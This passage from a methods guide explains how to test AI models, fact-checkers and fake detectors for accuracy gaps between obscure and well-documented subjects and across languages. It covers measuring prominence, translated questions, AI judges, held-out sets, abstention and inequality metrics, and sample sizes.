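Testing a detector on a few genuine clips of the councillor can reveal that it is bad, but not whether detectors get worse when there is less reference data. To measure that, the tester needs subjects that differ in how much material exists about them but are otherwise as similar as possible. The tester also has to establish the right answers, which is hardest for the subjects with the least material.

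### Measuring documentation

The best measure depends on what the system under test relies on.

| Measure | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions in the training text | Models answering from memory | Few developers publish the text |
| Independent sources found by a fixed set of searches | Models that can search | Results change, and copies can look like separate sources |
| Labelled examples in the same language and conditions | Detectors of fakes | Suppliers may not disclose them |
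| Wikipedia page views | A quick division into famous and obscure | Many subjects have no page |

Page views are the easiest measure to obtain, but they poorly predict which of two obscure subjects has more written about it. Mozafari and colleagues compared page views with counts of mentions in Dolma, the training text of the OLMo models, and found a correlation of only 0.003 for rarely mentioned people.

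However, the researchers drew 5,000 subjects of each type and kept only the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest. Leaving out the middle tends to raise the correlation, which was 0.76 across the whole set, so a full sample would probably show a smaller contrast.

Direct counts are better but take a lot of computing. Indexing Dolma took a week on 16 large computers, and the team also had to remove misleading short names, such as "us" for the United States. For a question about an election date, the tester should count documents that mention both the person and the date, because Kandpal and colleagues found that counts of the subject alone predicted accuracy much less well.

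When the training text is secret, a tester can ask a model which of two subjects is better known. Among rarely mentioned subjects, the larger OLMo model's choices had a correlation of 0.31 with the mention counts in its training text, but only 0.14 for people. The tester should use a different model from the one under test, because otherwise the test may sort subjects by what that model already knows.

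The councillor has no Wikipedia page, so the tester can measure obscurity by counting the independent sources that give the election date. To find them, the tester can search in Amharic and English for every common spelling of the name together with the village. Running the same kinds of search for every subject in the same week keeps the counts comparable.

Any line between "obscure" and "well documented" is partly arbitrary. *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge* (2024) separated subjects with 15 to 100 Wikidata links from those with fewer than three, and acknowledged that there was no agreed definition to follow. Publishing each subject's link count lets other people draw the line elsewhere.

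### Separating language from prominence

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of English questions about famous English speakers and 40% of Swahili questions about little-known Swahili speakers. The gap could come from the language or from the people's obscurity. Telling these apart requires two more groups of questions.

| Questions | Result if only obscurity matters | Result if only language matters |
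|---|---|---|
| In English, about famous English speakers | 90% | 90% |
| In English, about unknown English speakers | 40% | 90% |
| In Swahili, about famous Swahili speakers | 90% | 40% |
| In Swahili, about unknown Swahili speakers | 40% | 40% |

The first and last rows are the same in both columns, so a test with only those two groups can't identify the cause. Real results will usually fall between the columns, and the two problems may do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects.

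Also dividing cases by type, such as studio recordings and forwarded phone messages, doubles the strata from four to eight. A small newsroom may not be able to fill them all. It can instead test only one type, such as forwarded phone messages, and limit its conclusions to that type.

Each stratum also needs the same mix of questions. People can often guess a country from a name, but not an election date. If the obscure group had more questions about dates, it would look harder for that reason alone. *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge* avoids this by giving both groups the same number of questions about each kind of fact.

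The tester also has to decide which languages count as low-resource. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) sorts 30 languages into three tiers by their share of Common Crawl and two ratings of digital and institutional support. Tagalog is in the lowest tier despite having about 80 million speakers, because much of the Philippine internet is in English.

### Translated and native questions

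A tester can translate the English questions into Swahili or ask Swahili speakers to write new ones. Translation keeps the questions the same, but they may cover topics that matter mainly in the United States. New questions are more relevant to local users but may be easier or harder than the English ones.

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) compared the two approaches in 31 languages. Native speakers wrote 500 questions per language about locally relevant topics, and translators translated the English questions into the other 30 languages. For some languages, a model's score differed by up to 22 points between the local and the translated questions, but the ranking of the models did not change. Translated questions may therefore be good enough for choosing between models, but they can be misleading about which languages a model handles badly.

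A test's subject matter affects even how models rank. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ranked 29 models on MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, after machine translation into five Nordic and Baltic languages. They compared these rankings with rankings on tests written in those languages, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.89 for Swedish entrance and licensing exams, so the two tests agreed on the order of about 19 in 20 pairs of models. It was 0.51 for facts about Sweden, which means agreement on about three pairs in four. The test of Swedish facts was also the only one with open-ended answers, so the format may explain part of the difference.

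Poor translation can ruin a test. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026), three language specialists checked samples from 12 Icelandic tests. They found no valid items among 250 from a machine-translated HellaSwag. Fewer than 10% of the items from a machine-translated MMLU were valid, although that sample had only 28 items and the specialists often disagreed. A version of WinoGrande translated and adapted by people had no severely flawed items in a sample of 109. In another test, supposedly translated by people, the correct answer to one question was the country Turkey, but the translation used the Icelandic word for the bird.

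In the best design, Swahili and English speakers each write questions about people in their own communities, and human translators put every question into the other language. The tester can then ask about the same person in both languages. When Hupkes and Bogoychev asked their local questions in both the local language and English, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 6 points higher in the local language, while one version of Mixtral scored about 5 points lower. Some chat models failed to use the required answer format more often in English, so formatting may explain part of such a gap.

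### Telling namesakes apart

Shared names can create an apparent accuracy gap between famous and obscure people. Xion and colleagues found them in up to 30% of a test's questions about little-known subjects. Suppose a model would answer 60% of questions correctly in both groups, but 30% of the questions about obscure people involve someone with a famous namesake. If the model always answers those questions about the namesake, it will score only 42% on the obscure group (60% of the remaining 70%).

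Deleting questions about people who share a name would leave a test of people with unusual names. It would also remove many Ethiopians, who often share both of their names with others. Adding an identifying detail, such as "of the council in this village", is better. The tester should add the same kind of detail to questions about famous people, and make sure it doesn't give away the answer.

Xion and colleagues used links between Wikipedia subjects to tell namesakes apart. For people without a Wikipedia page, someone who knows the area has to check, for example, whether a village has had two councillors with the same name.

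Some shared names are worth including in the test. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) pairs famous and obscure subjects with the same name, such as Abe Lincoln the president and Abe Lincoln the musician. A system that always returns documents about the president would look accurate on a test with no questions about the musician.

### Finding the right answer

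When a written source exists, several people should check the answer independently. For MultiLoKo, one native speaker wrote each question from a Wikipedia paragraph and another reviewed it. Two more then answered it, and the team dropped the question if either thought the original answer was wrong or found the question ambiguous.

The minute book is probably the best source for the councillor. Two people who read Amharic should each copy out the date, and the tester should keep a photograph of the page. Even a simple date requires local knowledge, because the Ethiopian calendar is seven or eight years behind the Gregorian one. A councillor who took office in 2019 would appear in the minute book under 2011 or 2012. The answer key should give the date in both calendars so that the tester doesn't mark correct answers wrong.

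People can also check facts about themselves, as Monperrus did with his own biography. This works well for a place of study or a former job, but less well for anything the person might want to hide or has half forgotten. For those facts, the tester should compare the person's account with a written record, such as the minute book for a councillor, and drop the question if they conflict.

Models' answers can reveal gaps in the answer key. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) reports that many models gave the same unlisted answer to certain questions, and that it was a valid synonym. Agreement between models is a reason to check the key but not to change it, because models can share an error.

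### Inventing subjects

For an invented subject, the right answer is always that nothing is known about it. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made 62,411 such items, including "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real terms and names. They kept only those with no match in an earlier version of the Dolma corpus, which had over 2.6 trillion tokens. In a subset checked by web search, 4.6% of the items still appeared to exist, but removing those items did not change the findings.

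The wording of the question strongly affects the results. Gemini 3.6 Flash treated 6% of a sample of invented terms as real when asked whether they existed, but gave information about 42% of them when asked what they meant. Tests should therefore include questions that assume the subject exists, as users' questions usually do.

Invented subjects can partly stand in for rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and subject type, models that abstained more on invented subjects also abstained more on rare real ones (correlation 0.78). The correlation for common real subjects was 0.31. But the test has no invented people, and it needs questions about real subjects alongside the invented ones to identify models that decline everything.

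Inventing a person is harder than inventing a battle, because a made-up Amharic name probably belongs to somebody. Finding no match in Dolma doesn't rule this out, since many real villagers would have no match there either. The tester can also invent the village and check that it isn't on an official list of places, much as *HalluLens* (2025) checks some of its invented names against a fixed reference source. The grader should accept "I found nothing about this person" without requiring "this person does not exist".

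### Asking private people

A test on obscure subjects may need facts about people who never chose to be public. Badhe and colleagues list privacy among the open problems in improving models' coverage of rare knowledge, and it is equally a problem for testing. Asking a commercial chatbot about such a person gives the company their name, and the reply may contain a false accusation that someone later finds in the test results.

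The tester should ask for consent before running the questions. The request should explain which companies will receive the questions, who will read the replies, and whether anything will be made public. People should be able to see the questions about them and withdraw. Consent from a councillor doesn't cover the councillor's children, so questions about relatives need separate permission.

Testers should also ask only for what the test requires. The date somebody joined a council is usually enough to measure recall, and it concerns a public role. Questions about health, religion or criminal allegations are much riskier and add little. If a model invents a criminal allegation, the tester can count the error without publishing the allegation.

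Asking for consent also affects who is in the sample. People who agree may be more comfortable online, and better documented, than those who refuse. Recording how many people refused in each stratum at least shows where this bias is most likely.

### Checking an AI grader

A program can grade a date or a name by comparing it with the answer key. Longer answers need a reader, and testers often use another language model, called an AI judge, because it is cheap. But a judge that is weak in Amharic may miss the same errors as the model it grades.

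In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025), five models judged answers from five kinds of task. Each answer appeared in at least four languages, and the tasks covered 25 languages in total. The study measured consistency between languages with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is the share of pairs of verdicts that agree, and C is the share that would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average kappa was about 0.3, and agreement was particularly poor in low-resource languages.

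Every answer in the study was correct, so kappa could be low even when most verdicts agreed. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to reading questions. At that rate, about 95% of pairs of verdicts would agree by chance, so its kappa of 0.14 corresponds to actual agreement of about 96%. The mathematics results were more worrying. GPT-4o accepted 85% of the answers with a kappa of 0.24, which corresponds to about 80% agreement. This means it gave different verdicts on the same correct answer in two languages about one time in five.

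*When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) used both right and wrong answers. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged 83–95% of them correctly on two tasks. The reported kappas for agreement between languages, 0.18 to 0.44, are too low to describe verdicts on identical answers. If a judge is right 94.6% of the time in each of two languages, its verdicts can differ on at most 10.8% of answers, which implies a kappa of at least 0.78 when half the answers are right. Accuracy in each language, checked by people, is easier to interpret than these kappas.

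Researchers often don't check AI judges against human judgments or known answers where those checks matter most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI judges in multilingual or low-resource research. Eight included no such check in any language, and three of those eight used the judge on low-resource languages. Another paper built a judge for five languages but checked it against human ratings only in English.

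A tester can't correct for the errors by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The same review cites a study in which GPT-4 tended to score too generously, especially in lower-resource languages. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), by contrast, GPT-5.2 mostly gave lower scores than native speakers did in ten African languages, by amounts that varied with the language. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) tested AI judges on Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The judges rated GPT-2's language above that of a much newer Russian model, while native speakers preferred the newer one. The judges' scores correlated moderately with native speakers' scores on grammar (0.46) but hardly at all on correctness of language (0.16).

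Giving the judge an answer key helps only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct keys with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the key. GPT-4o's grading accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it often relied on what it had learned in training. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four question sets. The judges ignored the key more often when the substituted name was famous, so they may be fairly likely to follow it on a date from an obscure councillor's life. A tester can repeat this experiment in an hour or two by changing some keys and checking whether the verdicts change.

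*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging several judges' verdicts can't remove an error they all share, such as rejecting a correct answer missing from the key. The safest approach is to ask for short answers that a program can match, and to have native speakers grade a random sample of the remaining answers in every stratum without seeing the AI's verdicts. If the judge is less accurate in Amharic than in English, people should grade all the Amharic answers.

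### Keeping the questions out of the training data

Publishing a question about the councillor with its answer creates a new document that contains the answer. A search-equipped model could find it the same day, and later models could learn the date from it. Test scores would then rise even if models had become no better at answering questions about other councillors.

Test developers therefore keep some questions secret, called a held-out set. Burkert and colleagues publish scores and a few examples but none of the questions in use. Hupkes and Bogoychev released half of their questions and kept the other half, 250 per language, secret to score models that developers submit. The secret half comes from less-visited Wikipedia pages, so models could score lower on it because the subjects are more obscure as well as because the questions are secret. To detect leaks, a tester should split the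 questions at random, publish one half, and see whether later models improve more on that half.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Ingimundarson and colleagues were able to find the faults in the Icelandic tests because they could read the questions. An independent native speaker can inspect a secret test under a confidentiality agreement. Testing a company's chatbot still sends the questions to the company's servers, so the tester should check what the company is allowed to do with them and never send the answer key to the same service.

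Invented subjects are easier to replace than real people, because the program Jung and Gonen describe can generate new ones. Before each new round, the tester should repeat the searches for every subject, because a councillor who has since become a member of parliament belongs in a different stratum.

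## Scoring the test and reporting the gaps

The same graded answers can make a system look safe or dangerous, depending on how the tester turns them into figures. In an invented example, a newsroom tests an AI checker on three groups of subjects and calculates the error rate for each group as wrong answers as a share of all questions.

| Subjects | Share of users' queries | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
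| Well documented | 80% | 4% |
| Middling | 15% | 10% |
| Obscure | 5% | 30% |

### Choosing an average

Weighting each group by its share of queries gives

0.80 × 4% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.2%

At that rate, 10,000 queries will produce about 620 wrong answers. A newsroom can use this figure to decide how many people it needs to catch the errors, or to judge which of two checkers will make fewer overall.

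The plain average, which counts every group equally, is 14.7%. It is useful for comparing systems when nobody knows what users will ask, or when the tester thinks each group matters equally. But it depends on how the tester draws the groups. If the tester split the obscure subjects into people and events, each with an error rate of 30%, the average would rise to 18.5% even though the answers were the same.

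The worst group's error rate is 30%. An editor who wants to ask about the village councillor needs this figure, because the councillor belongs to that group. The figure is also useful for applying a minimum standard, such as a rule that no group's error rate may exceed 15%.

### Weighting by use or by harm

A developer could argue that weighting by use is the fair choice because it treats every query equally. Most queries are about well-documented subjects, so cutting the error rate on those by one percentage point prevents 16 times as many wrong answers as the same cut on obscure ones. This is a strong argument for a developer with a limited budget.

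But it assumes that every wrong answer does the same harm. If a checker falsely reports that a president took a bribe, journalists and the president's staff will quickly correct it. The councillor could lose their job over the same claim, and a reader may find no published source that contradicts it.

Suppose a wrong answer about an obscure subject does *h* times as much harm as any other. Total harm is then proportional to

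3.2 + 1.5 + 1.5*h*

where the three terms come from the well-documented, middling and obscure groups. When *h* is 1, obscure subjects account for 24% of the harm. When *h* is just over 3, they account for half of it, although they receive only 5% of queries.

The value of *h* is a judgment, and for some errors it is below 1. For example, a false report that a president has died could reach millions of people. A tester who weights by harm should publish the weights so that readers who disagree can substitute their own.

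Usage figures can also reflect past failures. If people stop asking about obscure subjects because the answers are poor, and the share of such queries falls from 5% to 2%, the usage-weighted error rate drops from 6.2% to 5.4% even though the checker has not improved.

### Separating wrong answers from abstentions

The error rates so far don't show how often the checker declined to answer. Suppose these are its full results for every 100 questions:

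| Subjects | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 94 | 4 | 2 | 98% | 4% |
| Middling | 82 | 10 | 8 | 92% | 11% |
| Obscure | 45 | 30 | 25 | 75% | 40% |

On obscure subjects, the checker answers 30% of all questions incorrectly. It leaves some questions unanswered, so 40% of the answers it does give are wrong. Someone who already has an answer from the checker about the councillor needs the 40% figure.

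Now suppose the developer makes the checker refuse every question about an obscure subject.

| Figure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Usage-weighted error rate | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| Plain average error rate | 14.7% | 4.7% |
| Worst group's error rate | 30% | 10% |
| Usage-weighted coverage | 96% | 92% |
| Obscure questions answered correctly | 45% | 0% |

All three error rates improve and overall coverage hardly falls, but the checker is now useless for questions about the councillor. The error rate among answers can be misleading in the same way. If the checker answered only five of the 100 obscure questions and got all five right, its error rate among answers would be 0%, but its coverage would be 5%. A tester should therefore report both figures for every group.

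Refusing can still be the better policy. Here it gives up 45 right answers to avoid 30 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers is based on the same trade-off.

Some rankings require a minimum share of right answers to guard against excessive refusal. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. The minimum has to apply within each group, because the checker that refuses everything obscure still answers 87.5% of users' queries correctly and would pass a minimum set for the whole test.

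Selective abstention can magnify differences in accuracy between groups, according to a 2021 paper by Jones and colleagues that Grimbly cites. Suppose a stricter confidence threshold cuts the checker's error rate on the questions it answers from 4% to 1% for well-documented subjects. If the checker's confidence doesn't predict correctness on obscure subjects, its error rate there will stay at about 40% however many questions it declines, and the gap will grow from 36 to 39 percentage points.

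### Measuring inequality with one number

A tester comparing dozens of languages may want one number for how uneven the results are. The nine-language study *Performance unfairness of large language models in cross-language fact-checking* used four measures, each of which is zero when every group has the same result. In the table, *x* is a group's error rate and μ is the plain average, 14.7%.

| Measure | Calculation | Value in the example |
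|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Square root of the average of (*x* − μ)² | 11.1 points |
| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation divided by μ | 0.76 |
| Gini coefficient | Average difference between two groups, divided by 2μ | 0.39 |
| Theil index | Average of (*x*/μ) × ln(*x*/μ) | 0.28 |

The Gini coefficient uses the average difference across all nine ordered pairs of the three groups, including each group paired with itself. The differences between groups are 6, 20 and 26 points. Counting each one in both directions gives a total of 104, so the average is 104/9, or 11.6 points. Dividing that by twice the mean (2 × 14.7) gives 0.39.

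*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) recommends the Gini coefficient for gaps between languages because it has several useful properties. For example, it falls when a weak language gains at the expense of a strong one. It also stays the same when every result changes by the same proportion, and this can hide a serious decline:

| Error rates | Gini coefficient |
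|---|---|
| 4%, 10%, 30% | 0.39 |
| 8%, 20%, 60% | 0.39 |
| 24%, 30%, 50% | 0.17 |
| 30%, 30%, 30% | 0 |

Doubling every error rate leaves the coefficient unchanged, and adding 20 points to each rate lowers it, which makes the checker look fairer. A score of zero, the best possible, could mean that the checker is as bad on presidents as it is on village councillors. The coefficient also doesn't show which group has the most errors, so it would still be 0.39 if that group were the well-documented subjects.

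The Gini coefficient also depends on whether it is calculated from errors or successes. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) applies it to accuracy. In the example, the shares of questions that the checker did not get wrong are 96%, 90% and 70%. The gaps between these shares are the same as those between the error rates, but the coefficient falls from 0.39 to 0.07. The lower figure alone would hide that one group's error rate is more than seven times another's.

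The Theil index is useful when groups fall into larger groups. *Fairboard* (2026), which measures how evenly healthcare models perform across patients, notes that the index splits exactly into inequality within groups and inequality between them. A tester covering 30 languages in three tiers could see how much of the inequality is between tiers and how much is between languages in the same tier. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) describes values near 1 as unequal, but the index's maximum depends on the number of groups. It is 1.10 for three groups and 3.74 for 42, so values from tests with different numbers of groups aren't directly comparable.

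The difference between the best and worst groups, here 26 points, is easier to understand than an inequality measure. Such a measure can help track many languages over time, but only alongside the error rates.

### How many questions each group needs

A small test can show a gap that doesn't exist or miss one that does. To plan the number of questions, the tester chooses a significance level, which is the chance of reporting a difference when the true error rates are equal, and a power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Common choices are 5% and 80%. For true error rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂, with an average of *p*, each group then needs about

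*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| True error rates | Questions needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 62 |
| 4% and 10% | 283 |
| 10% and 15% | 686 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,841 |

The invented newsroom could detect the large gap between middling and obscure subjects with 62 questions per group. Detecting a five-point gap, which is more typical of two similar languages, would take 686 per group.

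If the tester wants to compare error rates among answers, the formula gives the number of answers needed. At 75% coverage, getting 686 answers would take about 915 questions. Drawing questions at random from users' queries is inefficient because only one in 20 is about an obscure subject, so the newsroom would need about 13,700 queries to get 686 obscure ones. It is better to choose a fixed number from each group and apply the usage weights afterwards.

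Many tests are smaller than this. The nine-language study and AfriMMLU both have about 500 items per language, and AfriXNLI, another set that Grimbly used, has 600. With 500 separate questions per language, a tester has only about a 67% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 15%.

Using translations of the same questions usually helps, because the tester can compare two languages question by question. Asking each question several times helps much less, because the replies are not independent. Grimbly asked each AfriMMLU question in 17 languages and with the options in four different orders. To calculate intervals, Grimbly repeatedly drew random samples of questions, keeping all the answers to each question together. Drawing individual answers would have made the results look more certain than they were.

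### Languages with too few questions

For some languages, a tester may not be able to find 686 questions, or enough speakers to write and check them. One remedy is to pool languages. Seven low-resource languages with 100 questions each provide 700, enough to estimate how well the checker does in the group as a whole. But if the error rate is 8% in six of them and 50% in the seventh, the pooled rate is 14%, which is wrong for all seven. The tester should still publish the result for each language, however uncertain it is.

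An interval shows how uncertain a result is. If the checker gets 15 of 50 questions wrong, its error rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 19–44%. With 206 wrong out of 686, the rate is still 30%, but the interval narrows to about 27–34%.

Small samples also make the worst group look worse than it is. Suppose a tester asks 50 questions in each of 40 languages, and the true error rate is 10% in all of them. There is a 63% chance that at least one language will show an error rate of 20% or more by luck alone. The tester should ask new questions in the lowest-scoring language before reporting that it is the worst.

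The report should mark a language "not tested" if it has only a handful of questions, because a checker that makes no errors on ten questions could still have a true error rate of about 26%. The tester should choose the minimum number of questions before seeing the results, so that they can't set it to exclude a language with a poor score.

Untested languages should stay in the table, because removing them can make a system look fairer. In the example, the checker gets 94%, 82% and 45% of answers right in the three languages, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.15. Adding a fourth language in which it gets nothing right would raise the coefficient to 0.36.

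### What developers report now

AI companies usually publish test results for a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% accuracy on GMMLU, an exam-style test in 42 languages from French to Chichewa, and 93.0% on MILU, which covers English and ten Indian languages. The card's multilingual section has no results for individual languages. An average of 94.0% could mean 94% in every language, or 96% in 36 languages and 82% in the other six. The previous model averaged 93.6%, so Fable 5.1 did better overall but may have got worse in some languages. Anthropic acknowledges elsewhere in the card that output quality varies by language.

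In the card, Anthropic reports right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for AA-Omniscience. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. The net scores alone would have hidden this change because they were too close to tell apart. But Anthropic doesn't break down these results by language or by how well known the subjects are. The card dates from September, before the upgrade described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

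The hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. The section doesn't break down results by language or by the subject's prominence. It also doesn't report how often the model declines to answer, so a model could do well on both measures by declining.

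OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination and that the rates aren't estimates of how often errors occur in everyday use. The conversations may also include too few obscure subjects, because users can report only the errors they notice, and someone asking about an unfamiliar councillor is less likely to notice a wrong date.

Public rankings vary in how well they measure performance on obscure subjects. AA-Omniscience divides its questions by topic, but a topic such as law includes both famous and obscure cases. The 4.2% that Voss reports for Gemini 4 Carbon covers all the questions, so it doesn't show how the model did on obscure subjects. Tests designed to compare languages, such as M-GATE with its three tiers, are more informative.

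For detectors of fakes, the full TRIED checklist by anlen and Wojciak includes items on documenting test results, stating which languages cause problems and involving testers from different regions, but none on reporting an error rate for each language. Developers score themselves, with up to three points per item and a maximum of 177. One item covers whether accuracy is the same across demographic groups. A detector could fail that item and still score 174, so its total can hide a gap just as an average does. Turnitin's comparison of native and non-native writers, by length of text, is closer to what a teacher needs.

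### What to publish

The table shows what a published result should contain, using the invented checker and assuming 700 questions per group.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| System and date | Version, date of the test, and whether the checker could search the web |
| Groups | How the tester defined "obscure", and the language of the questions |
| Counts in each group | Obscure: 315 right, 210 wrong, 175 abstentions |
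| Error rate among answers, with an interval | Obscure: 40% (36% to 44%) |
| Coverage | Obscure: 75% |
| Averages, with their weights | 6.2% weighted by use; 14.7% with equal weights |
| Gaps in the test | Amharic: not tested |

Results for a detector should include separate counts for genuine and fake items, because a single accuracy figure can hide a high false positive rate. A comparison between languages should report both the raw gap and the gap adjusted for difficulty, as Grimbly recommends.

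Publishing the result of every question lets readers calculate averages with their own weights. Grimbly has released each model's confidence and correctness on every question. If a test includes private people, the tester can publish the group and the outcome for each question and leave out the names, the questions and the model's replies.
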